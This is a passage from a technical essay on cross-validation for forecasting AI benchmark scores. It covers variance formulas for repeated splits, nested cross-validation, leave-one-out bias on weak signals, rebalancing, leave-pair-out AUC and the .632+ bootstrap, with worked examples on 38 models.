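Nadeau and Bengio derived the variance of an average over random splits in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), and Eve and colleagues restate it. Let V be the variance of the error from a single hold-out split, and C the covariance between the errors from two random splits of the same dataset. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With K splits there are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and turning the sum into an average divides everything by K²:

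Var = [K × V + K(K − 1) × C]/K² = V/K + ((K − 1)/K) × C.

The first term disappears as K grows, and the second approaches C. The formula is exact for any forecasting method and any loss, but C is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio approximated C as V times the share of the data in the test set, which would be correct if the loss on a test case did not depend on which cases the method had trained on. With 20 per cent of the data in the test set, the variance under this approximation is 0.2 + 0.8/K times that of a single split.

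| Random splits | Relative variance | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The approximation works well for the mean-only forecast. The test share is 8/38, or 0.211, and the true correlation between two splits is 577/2,689, or 0.215.

The same approximation turns the misleading spread between splits into a usable standard error. If ρ is the correlation between two splits, the variance of the errors within one dataset is on average (1 − ρ)V. Replacing V in the formula with this observed variance, s², gives

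Var = s² × (1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ s² × (1/K + test size/training size).

The naive calculation uses only the 1/K term. For the 100 splits above, the corrected variance is 2,112 × (1/100 + 8/30) = 584, which gives a standard error of 24.2, compared with the true value of 24.5.

The correction is not always this accurate. O'Connell and Speiser show that, for large samples, it is right to first order when the method minimises the same smooth loss used to score it, as when a least-squares fit is scored by squared error. When the two losses differ, the corrected variance can be too large or too small. In one simulation, they scored a smoothing method by the squared error of its probabilities, which it had not been fitted to minimise. Refitting effects, which a formula for a fixed predictor ignores, made up 45 per cent of the first-order variance.

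The size of the test set matters most when there is only one split. In the running example, the error estimate from one split has a standard deviation of 52 with 30 models for training and 8 for testing, and 35 with 19 for each. With unlimited splits, the size hardly matters, since the standard deviation is 24.0 for 30/8 and 24.5 for 19/19.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, look for the best compromise between a well-trained predictor and a precise test. They show that, for symmetric noise with variance σ², the error remaining after subtracting the noise in each test score has a variance on m test cases of 4σ²/m times the predictor's average squared distance from the true values. Suppose a forecast misses true ability by 3 points on a 40-item benchmark with a noise variance of 62.5. On 8 test models, the remaining error would average 9 and have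 a standard deviation of 17, even if the evaluator knew the exact noise in every score.

McAlinn and Takanashi choose the test size that minimises the sum of the expected loss and this variance. The best size depends on the noise variance, which the analyst usually has to assume, so they recommend checking how the best k changes over a range of assumed values. Expressing scores as fractions instead of percentages could also change the recommended split, because the loss is in squared points and its variance is in points to the fourth power. The analyst can avoid this by changing the weight on the variance to match.

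### Which error cross-validation estimates

A standard error is only meaningful if we specify which quantity is being estimated, and cross-validation estimates a method's average error across training sets better than the error of the particular predictor fitted to the data. For the mean-only forecast, the leave-one-out estimate is 38/37 times the sample variance of the scores, while the predictor's true error depends on their sample mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the sample variance and sample mean are independent, so the estimate provides no information about how far the sample mean is from the true mean.

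The general proof by Bates and colleagues for least-squares regression works the same way. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (the distances between the data and the fitted line), while the predictor's true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the two are independent for given inputs. An analyst would therefore learn just as much about how good a particular fitted curve is by cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, they found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the predictor's true error. They also found a weak link for regression methods that shrink their coefficients towards zero.

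The distinction matters little in practice for the simplest methods. The true error of the mean-only predictor has an average of 102.6 and a standard deviation of only 3.7, far less than the standard error of 24. The distinction matters more for methods with many parameters relative to the number of cases, because the fitted predictor then depends more on which cases happen to be in the training set.

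### Error bars from one k-fold run

The usual error bar for k-fold cross-validation is the standard deviation of the n held-out errors divided by √n, as if they were independent. But the errors are related, because every case is both a test case and part of the training data for other folds. Bates and colleagues describe the dependence with three numbers: the variance of a single error (a₁), the covariance between two errors in the same fold (a₂) and the covariance between two errors in different folds (a₃). The variance of the average error is

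Var = (1/n) × a₁ + ((n/k − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n) × a₃.

The naive standard error assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. With 38 models, the weight on a₁ is only 1/38, so even tiny covariances make a large difference. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.02, the variance would be 1 + 37 × 0.02 = 1.74 times the naive value. This factor is the design effect again, with the whole dataset as one group.

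Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator based on a single k-fold run gives the right variance on average for every possible population, because a single run gives only one value of the average error. Let μ be the expected error. The square of an error has an expected value of a₁ + μ², and the product of two errors has an expected value of a₂ + μ² or a₃ + μ², depending on whether they share a fold. To get the variance, an analyst would have to combine these squares and products using the three weights in the formula. The weights add up to 1, so the result has an expected value of the variance plus μ². The analyst would then need to subtract μ², but the obvious estimate of it, the square of the average error, has the same expected value as the result, so subtracting it leaves zero.

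The theorem rules out a universal estimator, but an analyst can do better by making assumptions about the data or the method. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that essentially the naive interval is valid for large samples if the method is stable. A method is stable if replacing one training case barely changes the loss on a test case, apart from any change in the predictor's overall error. The proof also covers leave-one-out cross-validation.

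This seems to contradict a simulation by Bates and colleagues, in which the naive intervals were much too narrow. The simulation used 90 cases, 1,000 input variables and a form of logistic regression that gives most inputs zero weight. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

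The two papers differ in which error they estimate and in sample size. Bayle and colleagues' intervals are for the average error of the k predictors fitted during the run, so the intervals don't need to allow for how those predictors would differ on a new dataset. Their experiments used 700 to 11,000 cases and methods chosen for their stability, and most intervals had close to the intended 95 per cent coverage. The smallest dataset is 18 times as large as a collection of 38 models. Some other intervals have guarantees at every sample size, but in one of the regression experiments the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest of Bayle and colleagues' intervals.

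Naive intervals are not always too narrow. O'Connell and Speiser show that the terms these intervals leave out can be positive or negative, and are close to zero in large samples when the method minimises the loss being reported. For the mean-only forecast with leave-one-out, the naive standard error is typically about 23.6, close to the true 23.9. With 38 models, however, a few large squared errors dominate the calculation, so the standard error a group computes from its own data is typically off by about 30 per cent.

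In *Cross-validation failure* (2018), a paper about brain imaging, Varoquaux measured the size of these errors by comparing the accuracy estimated by cross-validation with the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on a large set of new data. With 100 cases, the error bars were about 10 percentage points either way, and the standard error across folds was far too small. The binomial formula predicts most of this uncertainty. In a test on 100 cases, 95 per cent of results fall within 9.8 points of a true accuracy of 50 per cent, or within 8.5 points if the true accuracy is 75 per cent. With 38 cases and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the range is about 16 points either way.

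### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues get around the limits of a single run by checking cross-validation against data it has not used. Their nested scheme has the following steps:

1. Divide the cases into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine folds to get an error estimate.
3. Fit the method to all nine folds and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
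4. Square the difference between these two numbers.
5. Subtract the variance of the average in step 3, estimated from the spread of the errors in that fold.

The subtraction is necessary because the fold set aside is small, so its average error is also noisy. The researcher repeats the procedure for every fold and for many random partitions, then averages the results. This average estimates the mean squared difference between the cross-validated error and the true error of the fitted predictor, and its square root replaces the naive standard error. The scheme also corrects the estimate for the smaller training sets used in the inner runs.

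Bates and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated data and on small samples from real datasets. All the intervals in the table were supposed to miss the predictor's true error 10 per cent of the time.

| Data | Cases | Naive intervals miss | Nested intervals miss | Width compared with naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, yes-or-no outcome, 20 inputs | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 correlated inputs | 90 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
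| Simulated, numerical outcome, 500 inputs | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Crop types from radar images | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The nested intervals are much more reliable, although with 50 communities they still missed the true error more often than they should have. The scheme takes about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. That is practical for a curve fitted to a few dozen benchmark scores, and even the example with 1,000 inputs took about ten seconds on a personal computer.

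Sample size is a bigger problem. With 38 models in ten folds, each fold has three or four models. For the mean-only forecast and folds of four, the squared differences in step 4 average about 6,000 and the variances in step 5 about 5,300. The result is the small difference between two large, noisy numbers, so it can be negative. To prevent absurd results, Bates and colleagues keep the standard error between the naive value and √10 (about 3.2) times that value. With very few cases, these limits may determine the width of the interval.

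### Leave-one-out and the number of folds

Textbooks and courses have often warned that leave-one-out has high variance. The argument is that any two of its training sets are almost identical, so the fitted predictors make similar errors and averaging them removes little noise. In the running example, any two training sets of 37 models share 36.

O'Connell and Speiser show that the argument leaves out the dependence within folds. In 2-fold cross-validation, two test models in different folds have predictors with no training data in common, but two in the same fold have the same predictor. Using fewer folds therefore makes some pairs of errors less dependent and others more so. In 2-fold, half the pairs have about twice as much covariance from shared training data as in leave-one-out and the other half have none, so the total is the same.

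They prove that the first-order variance of k-fold cross-validation, the part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, does not depend on k. The proof has three main conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one population, the splits do not depend on the data, and the order of the training cases does not affect the fit.
- Effects that depend on two or more cases jointly add variance that shrinks faster than 1/n.
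- As the training set grows, the influence of a single case on the estimate settles down, and the resulting variance is the same for every k.

The last condition normally holds when each fit uses only its own training set. It can fail when a setting depends on the size of the whole dataset. For example, an analyst might fix a penalty on large coefficients in advance for all 38 models, then apply it to training sets of 19 or 37.

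The remaining differences between values of k are of order 1/n². At that order, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, repeated or not, if joint effects of three or more cases are also negligible, pair effects stabilize as the data grow, and the first-order variance does not increase with the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser consider such an increase possible but think a well-behaved method should not show one.

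The mean-only forecast meets these conditions, and its standard deviation falls from 26.8 for 2-fold to 24.3 for 5-fold and 23.9 for leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser found the same order when they simulated a smoothing method on 250 cases and scored it by squared error. The first-order part is less reliable with 38 cases. It gives a standard deviation of 22.9 for the mean-only forecast, and even in their simulations with at least 250 cases, it differed from the measured variance by up to 23 per cent. Adding the effects of pairs reduced the largest difference to 6 per cent.

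O'Connell and Speiser also give a rule for using a fixed number of fits. If the two kinds of pair effect in their formula do not reinforce each other, a single run with as many folds as possible gives a less variable error estimate than repeated runs with fewer folds. For the mean-only forecast with 38 fits, the estimate's standard deviation is 23.9 with leave-one-out and 25.2 with random splits.

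The case for leave-one-out is weaker when forecasts are scored on pairs of models, such as by the share of pairs ranked correctly. Both forecasts in a pair have to come from the same fitted predictor, so ordinary k-fold can only compare test models in the same fold. Splitting 38 models into five folds allows 126 of the 703 possible comparisons, and leave-one-out allows none. Leave-pair-out holds out each pair in turn, so it covers all 703.

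Leave-one-out is not the right choice for every evaluation, despite its low variance. It can give below-chance results when there is almost nothing to predict, and related AI models violate the assumption of independent cases. But the overlap of its training sets is not a good reason to avoid it.

### What repeated splits can gain

Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, a researcher who puts 20 per cent of the data in the test set gets most of the benefit of repeated splitting from the first few splits. Eve and colleagues tested whether the benefit levels off that soon. They measured it as a sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of repeated splitting.

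To measure the gain, they took small study sets from much larger datasets and used the remaining data to find each predictor's true error almost exactly. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression (a stable linear method), 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for a regression on randomly generated features. On real medical images and customer reviews, gains reached about 11 after 20 splits.

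The gains differ because some methods keep making the same mistakes and others do not. Eve and colleagues calculate a redundancy, ω, from the cases that two splits both test. It is the correlation between the two predictors' losses on those cases, multiplied by the share of data in the test set. The gain from K splits is then approximately

G = K/(1 + (K − 1)ω).

If two predictors have identical losses on every shared case, ω is 0.2 and 200 splits give a gain of 4.9, which is almost exactly the result for ridge regression. A gain of 15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the predictors' losses on shared cases. Predictors that make different mistakes on the same cases provide new information, so averaging over them keeps reducing the noise.

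These results fit O'Connell and Speiser's theory, although the two papers give different advice. Repeating k-fold helps little with a stable method because one run already removes most of the split noise. A single run leaves more split noise when the joint effects of several cases are large, as they can be for flexible methods. Random starting points add another source of variation, which O'Connell and Speiser hold fixed or average out. A researcher who fits a straight line to 38 scores can therefore stop after one run of leave-one-out, while one who trains a neural network on them may benefit from many more splits.

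Eve and colleagues suggest computing the redundancy after three to five splits to decide whether to continue. This calculation becomes reliable with more than about 20 cases, when each test set has at least four or five. They also simulated datasets with 5 to 100 labelled cases. Every method gained from using more than 5 splits. The gain at 20 splits was a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, but gains were lower for the smallest datasets.

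The sample gain describes evaluation noise, the error that comes from testing a given predictor on a limited number of cases. It leaves out training instability, which is how much the fitted predictor's quality varies between training sets. Eve and colleagues subtract each predictor's own true error before calculating the variance, which removes this variation by design. A gain of 10 therefore does not mean that the variance of the whole error estimate is ten times smaller.

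Suppose evaluation noise contributes 80 units to the variance of a single split and training instability contributes 20. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and that the instability affects every split of a dataset equally because the training sets overlap so much. A gain of 10 reduces the 80 units to 8 but leaves the 20, so the total falls from 100 to 28, a factor of 3.6. Omitting training instability hardly matters for the mean-only forecast, because it accounts for only 22 of the 2,689 units of variance in a single split. The omission matters much more for a flexible method trained on 30 models.

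Training instability also affects which of two methods looks better. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on most single splits, but occasional training runs failed badly and pulled its average accuracy slightly below BERT's. BERT came first in 24 per cent of trials that used a single split and in 56 per cent of trials that used 20. Enlarging the test set of a single split did not help, because a larger test of one successful run gives no information about the runs that fail.

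## Bias in cross-validation when there is almost nothing to predict

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the least variable error estimates for simple methods, but it can make a forecasting method look worse than guessing. An analyst choosing a cross-validation scheme has to weigh two biases. Training-size bias arises because each fit uses fewer models than the final method will have. Distributional bias arises because removing a model from the training set shifts the average of the remaining scores. Leave-one-out minimizes training-size bias but is the scheme most exposed to distributional bias.

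### Training on fewer models

Suppose an analyst tries to predict benchmark scores from ten inputs that have nothing to do with them. The inputs are independent of one another and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst knows the population's average score, subtracts it, and fits one coefficient per input by least squares, with no intercept (constant term). All ten coefficients should be zero, but the fit picks up noise. If X is the table of inputs for the n training models and σ² is the variance of the scores, the errors in the coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaged over random inputs, (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by n − 11, so each input adds σ²/(n − 11) to the expected squared error on a new model:

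expected squared error = σ² × (1 + 10/(n − 11)).

The table gives this error in units of σ², next to the error of the training mean.

| Scheme | Training models | Ten random inputs | Training mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final method, all data | 38 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Leave-one-out | 37 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| 30/8 split | 30 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 2-fold | 19 | 2.25 | 1.05 |

The 1.37 in the top row is real error, not bias, because a method with ten useless inputs predicts about a third worse than the training mean. The bias is the gap between the top row and the rows below it. For the training mean, this gap never exceeds 0.03, but for the ten-input method it is 0.16 with a 30/8 split and 0.88 with 2-fold. The usual approximation, which adds σ²/n for each parameter, gives a 2-fold error of 1.53 instead of 2.25, so it is inaccurate with this few cases.

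Training-size bias can reverse the conclusion about a method when the inputs do carry information. If the ten inputs together explain 30 per cent of the variance, all the errors in the third column shrink by 30 per cent. The method then beats the training mean when fitted to all 38 models, with an expected error of 0.96, but does worse than the mean when fitted to 30, with an expected error of 1.07. Leave-one-out therefore gives the right answer on average here, while a 30/8 split gives the wrong one.

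Some measures have no training-size bias on pure noise. If the inputs are useless, any method puts a pair of new models in the right order half the time, whether it learned from 19 models or 37. So if rankings from cross-validation on random data are consistently right less than half the time, something other than the size of the training set must be the cause.

### How removing a score shifts the mean

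Let N models have an average score of μ. Removing model j, with score yⱼ, leaves a training mean of

μ₋ⱼ = (Nμ − yⱼ)/(N − 1) = μ − (yⱼ − μ)/(N − 1).

The training mean falls linearly as the held-out score rises, so their correlation is exactly −1. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) named this effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* and noted that the derivation requires no assumptions about the data or the method.

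Six models are enough to show this bias. Their scores are 38, 44, 49, 52, 55 and 62, which add up to 300 and average 50.

| Held-out score | Mean of the other five | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 52.4 | −14.4 |
| 44 | 51.2 | −7.2 |
| 49 | 50.2 | −1.2 |
| 52 | 49.6 | +2.4 |
| 55 | 49.0 | +6.0 |
| 62 | 47.6 | +14.4 |

The baseline forecasts the highest score for the weakest model and the lowest for the strongest. An analyst who correlated these forecasts with the actual scores would get −1 and might conclude that the method had learned a relationship but reversed its direction.

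In *LASSO* (2019), a thread on the mailing list of the software library scikit-learn, a user reported running leave-one-out cross-validation on 500 random cases with 30 random inputs and finding that predictions and outcomes were negatively correlated. The user had fitted a lasso, a regression that can set coefficients to exactly zero. Gramfort (2019) replied that the lasso had set all of them to zero, so every prediction was the mean of the training outcomes.

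This problem does not affect the mean squared error. In the example, the squared errors average 85.0, which is 1.2 times the sample variance of 70.8. This matches the correct factor for forecasting with a mean of five scores, 1 + 1/5. If the models are independent draws, a held-out score is uncorrelated with its training mean across many new collections. The negative correlation exists only within one collection, where the total is fixed and holding out a high score lowers the mean of the rest. Mean squared error compares each forecast with its own outcome before averaging, so its expected value is correct. Correlations and rankings compare forecasts from different fits, so shifts between fits count as if they were predictions.

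### Rankings worse than chance

Many capability forecasts concern yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model will cross a safety threshold. Models that cross it are positives, and the rest are negatives. A forecaster gives each model a probability of crossing. For every possible cut-off, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives with forecasts above the cut-off against the share of negatives with forecasts above it. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random positive has a higher forecast than a random negative, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing or for giving every model the same forecast.

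Suppose 19 of the 38 models are positives. Holding out a positive leaves a training set in which the share of positives is 18/37, or 0.486. Holding out a negative leaves a share of 19/37, or 0.514. A baseline that forecasts the training share ranks every positive below every negative and gets an AUC of 0. Negating the forecast gives an AUC of 1. Austin and colleagues ran this negative-mean predictor on random data and got the perfect score, although it would give all new cases the same number.

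When there is little to learn, ordinary methods predict values close to the training share, so they behave more like the baseline than like its negative. Austin and colleagues generated random outcomes with 20 random inputs and evaluated several methods by leave-one-out. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had an average AUC of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and a method that averages the five most similar training cases both averaged 0.48. The predictions of these two methods are further from the training share, so the shift in that share matters less.

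The effect weakens slowly as folds get larger. In datasets of 250 to 300 cases, the negative-mean predictor still had an AUC of 0.76 with four cases held out at a time and equal classes, and 0.88 when one class made up 10 per cent of cases. When 100 cases were held out, its AUC fell to 0.55.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found the same problem in 10-fold cross-validation. On random datasets, AUCs could fall below 0.3 when they pooled the predictions from all ten folds into one ranking. They explain that the log odds a classifier gives a case are the sum of a term for the inputs and a term for the class shares in the training set. As the signal weakens, the inputs' term shrinks and the class shares decide the ranking. In their simulations, a classifier that ignores class shares and picks the nearer class average showed no significant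 bias. A method can therefore score higher in a comparison because it is immune to the bias rather than because it forecasts better.

Accuracy can be biased too, although severe bias is rarer than with AUC. If the inputs are useless, the best rule is to predict whichever class is more common in the training set. Parker and colleagues credit Kohavi with noticing that when the classes are equal in size, taking out a case puts its class in the minority, so the rule gets that case wrong. For example, predicting whether each of 38 models scores above the median creates two equal classes, and leave-one-out then gives this rule an accuracy of zero.

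If a coin toss decided each model's class instead, only 13 per cent of collections would be perfectly balanced. The rule would average 57 per cent in the others, which brings the overall average back to 50 per cent. Splitting at the median always produces a balanced collection, the case in which the rule does badly.

The bias barely affects scores that change smoothly with the forecast. In the same median split, the baseline forecasts 18/37 for each positive and 19/37 for each negative. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), is 0.264, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. A reply in *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, makes the same point about the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It adds that two models tested on the same data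 are likely to share much of the bias, so the bias affects the difference between their scores less.

### Below-chance accuracy with balanced folds

Cross-validation can give poor results on a particular dataset even when every fold has the same class proportions. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, showed that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validated accuracy has a skewed distribution and can fall well below chance. This happens because the average inputs for each class also differ between the training and test sets. In 3-fold cross-validation, the difference between the two classes' averages in the full sample is two-thirds of the training difference plus one-third of the test difference. If the full-sample difference is zero, the test difference must be twice as large as the training difference and in the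 opposite direction.

Etzel (2016) illustrated this bias in a blog post, using two classes of 12 cases each whose true averages differed by 0.2 standard deviations. In one fold, the class with the higher average in the training set had the lower average in the test set, and the classifier got one of the eight test cases right.

The same bias occurs when fitting a slope. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin, with slope Σxy/Σx², and the full-sample slope is exactly zero. Leaving out model j changes the slope to −xⱼyⱼ/(Σx² − xⱼ²), so the forecast for model j is −xⱼ²yⱼ/(Σx² − xⱼ²), which always has the opposite sign to yⱼ.

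These results are skewed rather than biased. Collections in which the full-sample difference happens to be large give accuracies above chance, and if the cases are independent, accuracy still averages 50 per cent over many collections. A single below-chance accuracy therefore suggests that the sample shows hardly any effect. Etzel advises against reading it as a reversed signal and recommends looking for mistakes and ways to increase statistical power.

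### Why weaker regularisation looks better

Regularisation is a penalty that pulls a method's coefficients towards zero, which keeps its forecasts close to the training average. Suppose the forecast for each of the 38 models is the training share plus a contribution from the inputs. Suppose also that the data are pure noise, so the contributions are unrelated to the outcomes, and that they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between a positive's forecast and a negative's then has a mean of −1/37, or −0.027, and a standard deviation of s√2. The leave-one-out AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is 0.42 when s is 0.10, 0.17 when s is 0.02 and 0.03 when s is 0.01. A stronger penalty reduces s and so makes the method appear worse, although the true AUC is 0.5 in every case.

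An analyst who chooses the penalty with the highest leave-one-out AUC will therefore tend to choose one that is too weak, which increases prediction error when there is little to predict. With the ten useless inputs, the expected error is 1.37 with no penalty and 1.03 with a penalty so strong that the model predicts only the training mean.

In Austin and colleagues' random data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0 at every strong setting of the penalty and 0.48 at the weakest. They also reanalysed data on melanoma patients to predict side effects of immunotherapy. Leave-one-out selected a much weaker penalty than a version corrected for the bias. They did not test the two penalties on new patients, so the example shows that correcting the bias changes the selected penalty, but not that the stronger penalty forecasts better.

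Nested cross-validation, which tunes the penalty on inner folds and tests on outer ones, did not help either. The AUC on random data stayed below 0.5 whenever the outer scheme was leave-one-out. Tuning and testing by squared error or the log score avoids most of the bias, because neither requires ranking forecasts from different fits.

### Stratification and its limits

Stratification means giving every fold the same mix of classes. If the mix is exactly the same, each class's share of the training data stays constant and distributional bias disappears. Austin and colleagues tested this on random data, holding out five cases at a time. The average AUC was 0.50 when one class made up 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the data. When it made up 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, five cases could not reproduce the mix and all the AUCs were below 0.45. In a similar example from Parker and colleagues, splitting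 30 cases into ten folds leaves three per fold, so no fold can hold equal numbers of two classes.

Exact stratification of 38 models is rarely possible. It works with 19 positives and 19 negatives, which can be split into 19 folds with one of each. With 12 positives and 26 negatives, the only exact division is into two folds, because 2 is the only number above 1 that divides both. Each fit then uses 19 models, and the ten-input method's measured error rises to 2.25. With 11 positives and 27 negatives, no exact division exists.

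Repeated random splits are more flexible because the researcher can draw a fixed number from each class for the test set, for example 3 of the 12 positives and 5 of the 26 negatives. Every training set then has 9 positives and 21 negatives. This mix differs slightly from that of the whole collection, but it is the same in every split, so it cannot be correlated with anything in the test set.

### Rebalancing the training set

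Rebalanced leave-one-out keeps nearly all the data. For each held-out model, the researcher also removes a randomly chosen model of the opposite class from the training set. With 12 positives and 26 negatives, every fit uses 11 positives and 25 negatives. In Austin and colleagues' tests on random data, this brought both the negative-mean predictor and logistic regression to an average AUC of 0.5. Parker and colleagues had described the same procedure in 2007 as balanced leave-one-out, along with a k-fold version that removes at most one case per class from each training set.

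Fitting to 36 models instead of 37 raises the expected error of the ten-input method only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.40. The random choice of which model to remove adds some noise, which the researcher can reduce by repeating the procedure and averaging the results.

For numerical scores, an exact match may not exist. Austin and colleagues remove the case that brings the training mean as close as possible to the overall mean without passing it, and remove nothing if no case qualifies. Going past the overall mean would create a positive link and inflate the results. In the six-model example, the procedure works like this:

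| Held-out score | Training mean before | Also removed | Training mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 52.4 | 62 | 50.0 |
| 44 | 51.2 | 55 | 50.25 |
| 49 | 50.2 | none | 50.2 |
| 52 | 49.6 | 49 | 49.75 |
| 55 | 49.0 | none | 49.0 |
| 62 | 47.6 | 38 | 50.0 |

The correlation between the held-out score and the training mean weakens from −1 to −0.37. On random numerical data, Austin and colleagues found that rebalancing raised the median R-squared from −0.016 to −0.009. Part of the remaining shortfall below zero may be genuine, because a regression fitted to noise predicts worse than the plain average, although they treat zero as the correct answer.

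Leaving the training sets alone and adjusting each forecast for its training average afterwards can inflate the AUC. In a 2024 preprint, Austin, Pe'er and Korem tested this adjustment on a method that copies the outcome of the single most similar training case, so its forecasts are all 0 or 1 and most of them are tied. The training share of positives is lower whenever a positive is held out, so adjusting for it breaks the ties by ranking positives above negatives. On random data with very unequal classes, the AUC rose above 0.8. The adjustment worked as intended for logistic regression, but an analyst can't always tell in advance which kind of method they are dealing with.

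### Leave-pair-out

Leave-pair-out cross-validation changes which forecasts are compared instead of changing the training data. The researcher holds out one positive and one negative, fits the method to the rest, and checks whether the positive gets the higher forecast. The AUC is the share of all such pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting as half. Both forecasts in a pair come from the same fit, so any shift in the training average affects them equally and doesn't change their order.

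Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, tested leave-pair-out cross-validation on simulated samples of 30 cases, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. With ten random inputs, leave-pair-out estimates had almost no bias for either ridge regression or a nearest-neighbour method, while leave-one-out estimates were far too low. With 1,000 random inputs, the leave-one-out bias disappeared for ridge regression, presumably because the forecasts then varied so much that the shift in the average no longer mattered.

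When they added a real signal, every scheme gave results that were somewhat too low. This is training-size bias again. A method with something to learn does better with more cases, and leave-pair-out trains on two fewer cases than the final method.

With 19 positives and 19 negatives, leave-pair-out needs 361 fits instead of 38, which is trivial for a regression but not for a neural network. A more basic limitation is that leave-pair-out produces no overall ranking. Each pair has its own fit, so model A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. An analyst who wants the ROC curve, for example to choose a cut-off for an alarm, needs one ranking of all the models. Montoya Perez and colleagues produce this ranking with a tournament, in which they hold out every pair, including pairs from the same class, and rank the models by their number of wins. This takes 703 fits for 38 models. The tournament's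 AUC estimates were about as accurate as those of plain leave-pair-out with ridge regression, but slightly too low with nearest neighbours on simulated data.

Parker and colleagues recommend another way to keep comparisons within a fit, which is to calculate an AUC for each fold and average the results. This also avoids distributional bias, but each fold needs at least one case of each class. In 5-fold cross-validation of 38 models split evenly between the two classes, each fold has only 12 to 16 pairs to compare if the classes are spread as evenly as possible across folds.

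Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) compared leave-one-out with four other schemes for penalised and unpenalised regression, using simulated datasets of 50 and 100 cases. Leave-one-out gave the least accurate AUC estimates. In the least favourable setting, its estimate for ridge regression was 0.274 too low, about four times the bias for logistic regression without a penalty. Its Brier scores were nearly unbiased, as expected for a measure calculated separately for each case. Leave-pair-out, repeated 5-fold and two kinds of bootstrap all estimated AUC better, but the differences among them were too small to firmly recommend one.

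### The bias when there is something to predict

Distributional bias has less effect on AUC as forecasts begin to separate the classes. Suppose forecasts average 0.2 higher for positives than for negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each class, so the true AUC is 0.83. In a balanced collection of 38 models, the shift of 0.027 lowers the leave-one-out AUC to 0.79. For a heavily penalised method fitted to pure noise, the same shift lowers the AUC from 0.5 to nearly zero.

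Corrections on published medical datasets were small. When Austin and colleagues replaced leave-one-out with the rebalanced version, the AUC for predicting preterm birth rose from 0.692 to 0.697, and the AUC for side effects of immunotherapy rose from 0.817 to 0.833. The AUCs of two methods for detecting chronic fatigue syndrome rose from 0.818 to 0.824 and from 0.796 to 0.817. These studies differ in size and method as well as in signal strength, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of signal strength. When Austin and colleagues varied the noise in simulated data, the bias grew as the signal weakened.

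Rebalancing made a much larger difference when the signal was weak. Austin and colleagues cut 49 public datasets down to 50 cases each, and rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under leave-one-out, but none was below 0.4 after rebalancing. When they made the task harder by compressing the inputs to two summary variables, the lower-quartile AUC was 0.06 under leave-one-out and 0.54 after rebalancing. Researchers can treat distributional bias as a detail when the AUC is 0.7, but they can learn very little about a method from a leave-one-out AUC of 0.3.

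### The .632+ bootstrap

The bootstrap can have the opposite bias and make a useless method look good. The .632 bootstrap gives a weight of 0.368 to training error and 0.632 to the error on left-out cases, but training error is meaningless for a method that memorises. A method that copies the outcome of the most similar training case has a training error of zero. If the outcomes are balanced yes-or-no noise, its error on left-out cases is 50 per cent, and the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 50, or 31.6 per cent.

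Efron and Tibshirani introduced the .632+ bootstrap in 1997 to correct this. It uses the no-information error rate, γ, which is the error the method would have if inputs and outcomes were unrelated. The analyst estimates γ by scoring every forecast against every outcome instead of only its own. If a share p of the outcomes and a share q of the forecasts are positive, then γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The next step is to measure how far the method has overfitted, on a scale from 0 to 1:

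R = (left-out error − training error)/(γ − training error).

The weight on the left-out error is then

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R),

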